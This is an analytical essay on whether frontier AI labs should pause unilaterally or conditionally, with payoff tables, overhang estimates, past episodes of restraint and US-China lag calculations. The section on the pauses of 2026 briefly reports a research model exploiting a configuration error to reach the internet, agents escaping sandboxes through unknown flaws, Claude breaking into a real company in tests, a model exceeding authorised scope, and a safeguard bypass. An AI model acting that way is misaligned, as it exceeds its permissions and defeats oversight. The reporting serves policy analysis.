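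Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) writes that Alexander concedes the point deep into his post. In Irving's version, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped capability research, either just its frontier training runs or its small capability experiments too. It moves the affected staff to product work and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), so rivals can't simply hire them. If other labs don't follow, it resumes training.

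A table with two labs shows why the option to resume matters. Lab A is considering a pause. Lab B will either keep racing regardless or pause if A pauses first. The numbers are invented and represent how good A considers each outcome, counting both safety and profit, with the current race set at 0.

| Lab A's choice | Lab B races on | Lab B follows |
|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 0 | 0 |
| Stop for good | −6 | 10 |
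| Pause, and resume if B doesn't follow | −1 | 10 |

Racing scores 0 even if B is willing to follow, because nobody stops first. If $p$ is the probability that B follows, stopping for good has an expected score of $10p - 6(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 37.5%. The conditional pause has an expected score of $10p - (1-p)$, which is positive once $p$ passes about 9%. Between those two probabilities, racing is better than stopping for good but worse than a conditional pause. Below about 9%, the futility argument holds and A should keep racing.

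The table assumes that B is equally likely to follow either kind of halt, but B may be more likely to follow a permanent one. If B expects A to be back in three months, it can wait, whereas a company giving up its whole business is hard to ignore. If the chance that B follows were 5% after a pause and 45% after a permanent stop, the pause would be worth −0.45 and the stop 1.2. The difference would have to be about that large to support the critics of conditional pauses, and there is no evidence either way because no leading company has tried to stop for good.

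Irving also disputes the claim that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do than to pause outright. A company that makes such a promise has to decide whether its condition has been met, and the evidence will usually be ambiguous. A rival may have stopped its largest run but continued with smaller ones, or may have paused only because its new data centre wasn't ready. He argues that companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that goes first can at least define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and adapt the definition later if others want to join.

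His own version postpones the problem without removing it, since the company still has to judge whether to resume. Mistakes can use up the whole benefit. Take $p$ at 20%, which makes the conditional pause worth 1.2 if A always judges correctly. Now suppose that A misreads the evidence 30% of the time. When B has followed, A sometimes resumes by mistake and restarts the race, for a result of 0. When B is racing, A sometimes stays out for good, for a result of −6. The pause is then worth

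$$0.2 \times (0.7 \times 10) + 0.8 \times (0.7 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times (-6)) = -0.6,$$

slightly worse than racing. If A is wrong only 10% of the time, the pause is worth 0.6 and is the best option again. Better ways of checking what rivals are doing would therefore make even a pause by one company more attractive.

### What happens when a pause ends

Another objection is that a pause creates an overhang, a store of progress that then arrives all at once. Suppose training runs normally become four times as large each year. If every developer stops training for a year but keeps buying chips, its first run afterwards can be four times as large as its last one. If a share $k$ of the missed progress returns this way, a pause of $T$ months delays the field by only $(1-k)T$ months. The jump may also skip the intermediate models that researchers would have used to find out what was going wrong.

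The strength of the objection depends on what the developers stop. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has modelled a six-week delay to the first and longest stage of a training run while research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. By that estimate, developers would recover about 94% of the lost time. They would recover much less if the pause also covered experiments, because they would have no new methods ready when it ended. A government could also limit how quickly training runs may grow afterwards.

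If only one company pauses, its rivals keep releasing models, so the frontier doesn't jump when that company resumes. An overhang helps the company that paused, because the more it can catch up, the less a failed pause sets it back.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment drives most short-term progress and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter" from which the field might not recover. The economist Robin Hanson warns in *This Time Is Always Different* (Overcoming Bias) that committees with the power to delay a change until it seems good have typically blocked it indefinitely. A winter and an overhang of unused chips can't both happen in full, because new chips would pile up only if some investors stayed, expecting the field to restart.

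Grace finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it. This seems right about the long run, but fear has held back nuclear power for decades in some countries.

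Hanson also doubts that researchers would learn much during a pause, because most of what people know about AI comes from experience with it. Amodei once had a similar view. He writes in his first essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models to prepare for dangerous ones was like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He now thinks that current models offer an almost endless supply of insights, and that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. As Rodriguez points out, people could go on using and studying today's chatbots even if nobody built a more powerful one.

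### Pacing everyone at once

Nearly everyone in this dispute would prefer a slowdown that covers all the leading companies. The employees' letter of July 2026 was a cautious step towards one. Its 1,224 signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. As Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories appealed to government because a slowdown needs a neutral body that can verify it and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

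Paul Christiano was more relaxed about acceleration in his earlier arguments, but he now goes further than the letter. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he thinks developers should probably slow down immediately, until the world has the security and governance to slow down later, when it matters most.

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He stresses that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right",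 but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. It also notes that Anthropic was then preparing for a possible stock market listing, and that investors would expect rapid growth.

The second essay, published on 30 November, turns this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit, the most concrete of the five, would require a developer with a significantly more capable new model to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future frontier models. Outsiders could still buy the model in the meantime. The rule targets the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

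Lifland likes the idea but thinks the period is too short. In his model, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if kept up throughout. These are medians from very wide distributions, and the model rests on many assumptions that nobody has been able to test.

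Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time the world needs. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so in his view a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. Irving's conditional pause is the same idea applied to companies instead of countries. In July, Lifland's colleagues Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen had proposed a deal between the major powers that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

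Any such rule has to be based on something measurable. Nathan Lambert argues in ModelTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, which is a serious problem for a law that applies to "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Chips are easier to count than capabilities, but a cap on compute becomes less effective as software improves.

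Competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement to slow down. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among the leading labs not to release better products could look like a cartel's promise to limit output. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. When the American government sued the National Society of Professional Engineers over its ban on competitive bidding, the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, which could be a law that requires the slowdown or an exemption that permits it.

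A company that decides by itself to pause avoids most of this risk, since the ban covers agreements. But a conditional pause is harder to keep legal, because the more openly a company promises to stay out as long as a named rival does too, the more its announcement looks like an invitation to agree.

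## How rivals respond when a leader holds back

AI companies have sometimes kept a finished model to themselves, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for a while. These episodes are the best available evidence of what rivals do when a leader holds back, though nobody knows what the rivals would have done otherwise. The effect also depends on what the leader holds back. A company that delays a release can keep improving the model in private while rivals get nothing new to copy, whereas one that stops research loses ground because rivals can still copy the models it has already released.

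### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but not the training data or the training code. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

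By then outsiders had built their own. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a model of the same size that performed about as well. They estimated that training cost about $50,000. They followed the description in OpenAI's paper to get similar training text, and adapted the code of Grover, a comparable model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Among large companies, Nvidia announced a model with 8.3 billion parameters in August, and Google released one with 11 billion in October.

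Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, did hold back. He announced his own replication in June and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His model turned out to be much weaker than the original, so his restraint probably made little difference.

In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the delay was unnecessary, or that it gave people time to prepare. The case is also weak evidence of what a halt to research would do, because OpenAI continued its own research, which led to GPT-3 the following May. Two graduates could not replicate a frontier model today, since training one costs far more than $50,000, but a rival company could.

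Anthropic's early restraint went further because the company also kept quiet about its model. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It later said it was wary of demonstrations that might speed up the field. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the public had already seen something similar when Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

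If releasing Claude in the summer of 2022 would have set off the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT, Anthropic delayed that rush by about five months. If the public would have ignored a chatbot from a little-known start-up, the delay was close to zero. Any delay could last only until another company with a similar model chose to release it. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they worried that rivals would release chatbots first. If Anthropic was one of the rivals they had in mind, its unreleased model may have added to the pressure.

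### The pauses of 2026

The restraint of 2026 was mostly brief and partial, and some of it was involuntary.

| Episode | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | Customers' access to the model | 12 June to 1 July |
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, though the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
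| Anthropic's partial pause | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI's September pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Apparently still shelved in November |

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the American government forced it off the market. In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) describes a private Commerce Department letter that restricted foreign access. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that Amazon had told officials about a way around the model's safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable to fix insecure code. He adds that older models from Anthropic and OpenAI could easily find the same weaknesses. Even without Fable, Anthropic had the best model on sale by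 one index, which put Claude Opus 4.8 slightly ahead of GPT-5.5.

On 16 July, fifteen days after Fable's return, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that the company claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models, including Fable. Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, writes that independent evaluators placed it third on a leading index, behind two American systems. Moonshot must have done most of the work before Fable's 19-day suspension, because training such a model takes months. During the suspension, it also had no new Fable output to copy.

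Restrictions can still send customers to rivals. Cain describes how Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading American models to investigate the July attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

That attack also led to OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the two weeks to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so customers can't have waited long. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, evidently didn't expect other developers to stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety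 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes him on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the new protections weren't enough. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how they did this and reached the live internet. After fixing the flaws, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

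The public knew about the pause by 25 September. A rival that wanted to match it therefore had about six days to decide, and for three weeks afterwards it could have believed that OpenAI was still holding back. Under a conditional pause, a company would have to decide whether to resume based on signals like this one.

No rival announced a matching halt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped, although it must have finished the model earlier. Its partial pause in August looks more like a response to OpenAI, but Cain reports that Anthropic had also searched the records of 141,006 tests and found three in which Claude had broken into a real company. Both companies were reacting to similar accidents, so Anthropic might well have paused without OpenAI's example. It still finished training three stronger internal models between July and October, so the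 pause can't have covered most of its work.

Anthropic and Google kept releasing models after OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model because in internal tests it didn't reliably keep to the scope the company had authorised. In a November comparison of leading models, OpenAI's entry was still GPT-6 Astra, behind newer models from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI may have lost the top position because of the delay, but nobody outside the company can tell without public scores for GPT-6.1. OpenAI could still learn from the model it had shelved.

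These episodes can't show what rivals would do if a leader stopped for half a year. Eleven days is shorter than most estimates of the leaders' advantage, so nobody had to change their plans. Rivals also had financial reasons not to follow. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, notes that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei called for a slower pace, while both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". His remark appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times and was quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). The three voluntary pauses show that his prediction was too sweeping, but no company is known to have slowed down because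 a rival had.

### How much of China's progress depends on America

If all the leading American companies slowed down together, Chinese developers would be the ones to catch up. Their measured lag of about seven months doesn't show how fast they would catch up, because some of their capabilities come from the companies that would be slowing down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap would be if America slowed. They separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what those labs get through American models, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and espionage.

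The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates how much distillation helps Chinese labs catch up in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, summarises the calculation in a December 2026 analysis. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

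The conversion from compute to time is easier to examine as a formula. If every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, an advantage of $R$ gives a lead of

$$L = 13 \times \frac{\log R}{\log 16} \text{ months}.$$

Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months. The 6.5 months recovered through distillation equal two doublings, so distillation helps Chinese labs about as much as quadrupling their compute would. This fits Anson Ho's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

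The remaining 6.5 months also match the measured lag. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because IFP's researchers already knew the lag and the R1 experiments gave very different savings on different tests. The conversion from advantage to months is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months, and Chinese labs would somehow have to be making up much more than 6.5 months.

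Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. This seems to support IFP's estimate, but it may not be an independent opinion, because Khan co-wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for IFP with Fist and other colleagues.

ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs gain somewhat more than 6.5 months, because they also copy in other ways. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same datasets and training environments as the leaders for perhaps a tenth of the price, and spend the difference on something else.

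### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk uses these figures to compare two policies. One limits what American companies put into development, such as their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. The other lets them keep building but makes them hold finished models longer for safety tests.

ChinaTalk judges that limits on inputs would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability needs a multiple of the compute used for the last. The table applies IFP's conversion to cuts in American compute and gives the resulting leads in months. The last two columns are based on different assumptions about copying.

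| American compute kept | Advantage over China | Lead without copying | If copying recovers half the lead | If copying always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16× | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 12× | 11.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 8× | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 4× | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

If Chinese compute stayed the same, halving American compute would shrink the American lead by between a quarter and a half, and cutting American compute to a quarter could eliminate the lead. These estimates apply after both sides have adjusted, since American companies would keep the models they already had.

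The effect of a limit on automated research is harder to estimate. Epoch AI points out that developers with more compute can run more of the best AIs to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stays the same. Under such a limit, America might keep its present lead but give up the chance to extend it.

Delaying releases works differently, because the leading labs keep improving their models. In its example, ChinaTalk assumes that copying gains Chinese labs about six months. If American companies hold back their models for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change.

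The timing matters, though. Suppose Chinese labs always match an American model seven months after its release, and American companies, which normally keep a model for two months before releasing it, now keep it for eight. The table measures the American lead in months of ordinary American progress.

| Months after the change | Lead of the best released model | Lead of the best unreleased model |
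|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 13 | 7 | 15 |

For the first six months, American labs release no new models, while Chinese labs are still copying the old ones and nearly catch up with the released models. The Chinese labs then run out of newer models to copy, just as American releases resume. After 13 months, they are as far behind the released models as before, and further behind the unreleased ones.

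This case is extreme because it assumes that Chinese labs advance only as fast as American companies release things to copy. If they copied nothing, they would stay nine months behind the unreleased models and one month behind the released ones for as long as the delay lasted. The real result should lie between the two cases. ChinaTalk expects delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. But after six months both cases give the same figures, so people would probably announce that China had caught up before anyone could know whether the policy had failed.

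Delays have a serious drawback for anyone who wants more time to prepare because, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, they don't slow the growth of capabilities. Companies would have the most powerful models internally just as soon, and fewer outsiders could study them. American companies would also lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that the money would necessarily go to Chinese labs.

### How reliable the estimates are

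Nobody outside the companies knows the true gap between American and Chinese labs. ChinaTalk adds two months to the public figure because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly. This is a personal estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with IFP's. If the true lead is nine months and compute alone should produce a lead of 13, copying closes only four months of the gap. Copying could still close 6.5 months if American labs also had better methods, which ChinaTalk thinks likely. A delayed release would hold Chinese labs back less if they gain less from copying.

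The compute advantage can also change quickly. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. By then, Zhipu AI had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips. Under IFP's conversion, increasing the American advantage from 16-fold to 32-fold would add 3.25 months to the lead. Smuggling or better Chinese chips could shrink the advantage again. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years but is much less certain about later years.

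American companies have also made copying harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But both companies expect or face attempts to get around such measures, and customers can still see much of what a model does when it writes software, including the tools it calls. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. If it does, outsiders won't easily be able to separate the effect of the defences from that of the tighter chip rules, so the change won't be a clear test of IFP's estimate.

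One early comparison shows no widening of the gap between leading developers and their rivals. A commenter on Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a level GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed exactly six months earlier. However, Moonshot could have collected most of its data before the new defences took effect, so later models will be more informative.

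Chinese labs could also respond to a shortage of American models by doing more original work. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The reported reasons include fear of the American government and the view that a lab that copies Claude can keep closing the gap but will find it hard to get ahead. If other Chinese companies came to agree with him, cutting off copying might slow them at first but make them stronger rivals later.

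Chinese researchers disagree about their prospects. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought catching up in three to five years was realistic, but named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main obstacle.

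Epoch AI's view that copying probably can't close a tenfold compute gap is a judgement, too. Epoch AI calls the evidence limited and allows that another breakthrough like reasoning models could change the result. The view also concerns broad ability, and copying one narrow skill takes much less compute. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs are closest to American ones in software work that a model does by itself, which is also useful for hacking and AI research. Zhipu AI claimed that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that nobody had independently verified the result. Still, an average lag of seven months could hide a much smaller lag in the skills that worry governments most.

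### "Every month counts"

Many American politicians think that any slowdown would give China the lead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that America would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. David Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, put the American lead at "only six to nine months" and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei accepts a version of this argument. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and that beyond this point Chinese projects would pull ahead.

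The danger is greatest if American companies stop research but keep selling their models. If their lead is nine months, Chinese labs that kept up their usual pace would match the best released models in about seven months and the unreleased ones two months later. They would probably take longer, because they would run out of newer models to copy. But a government that believes the most powerful AI will decide the balance of power may not want to count on that delay, especially if it can't see what Chinese labs have built.

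Abu Baker argues that America could slow down for a month without losing its lead, and with a six-month lead that is true. Sacks could agree and still object. If American companies use their lead to repair vulnerable software before a Chinese lab matches their best hacking model, a one-month slowdown would leave them five months for repairs instead of six.

Ordinary safety rules are a much smaller burden than a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the rules under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training. By IFP's conversion, losing 2% of compute equals a delay of about three days. This estimate covers testing, disclosure and audits, but not a cap that halves a company's compute.

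It isn't clear how large a lead would be enough for the leader to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead first, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the question is partly psychological, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. Anthropic has argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it would benefit commercially from those controls. Fist and colleagues also want a longer lead, to allow more time to manage the risks, though they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the downsides.

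All these calculations assume that Chinese companies always go as fast as they can, but in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, they held up releases for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a guest on ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. Beijing acted for its own reasons, mainly to control political content. It might act again if a Chinese model became good enough at hacking to threaten China's own systems.

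It is much harder to say whether Beijing would respond to American restraint. Chinese commentators quoted by Sputnik see talk of slowing down as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they can point out that Amodei's proposal comes with tighter limits on chips for China. Noahpinion argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if America is comfortably ahead. Tighter chip limits could therefore give America more time but also make China less willing to slow down.

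Any deal would also depend on what each side can see of the other's progress. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. A ChinaTalk essay describes a possible outcome in which the most powerful Chinese model stays inside labs and ministries, and foreigners hear only rumours of it. If American companies held back their best models too, neither government could still use public scores to tell whether the other had slowed down.
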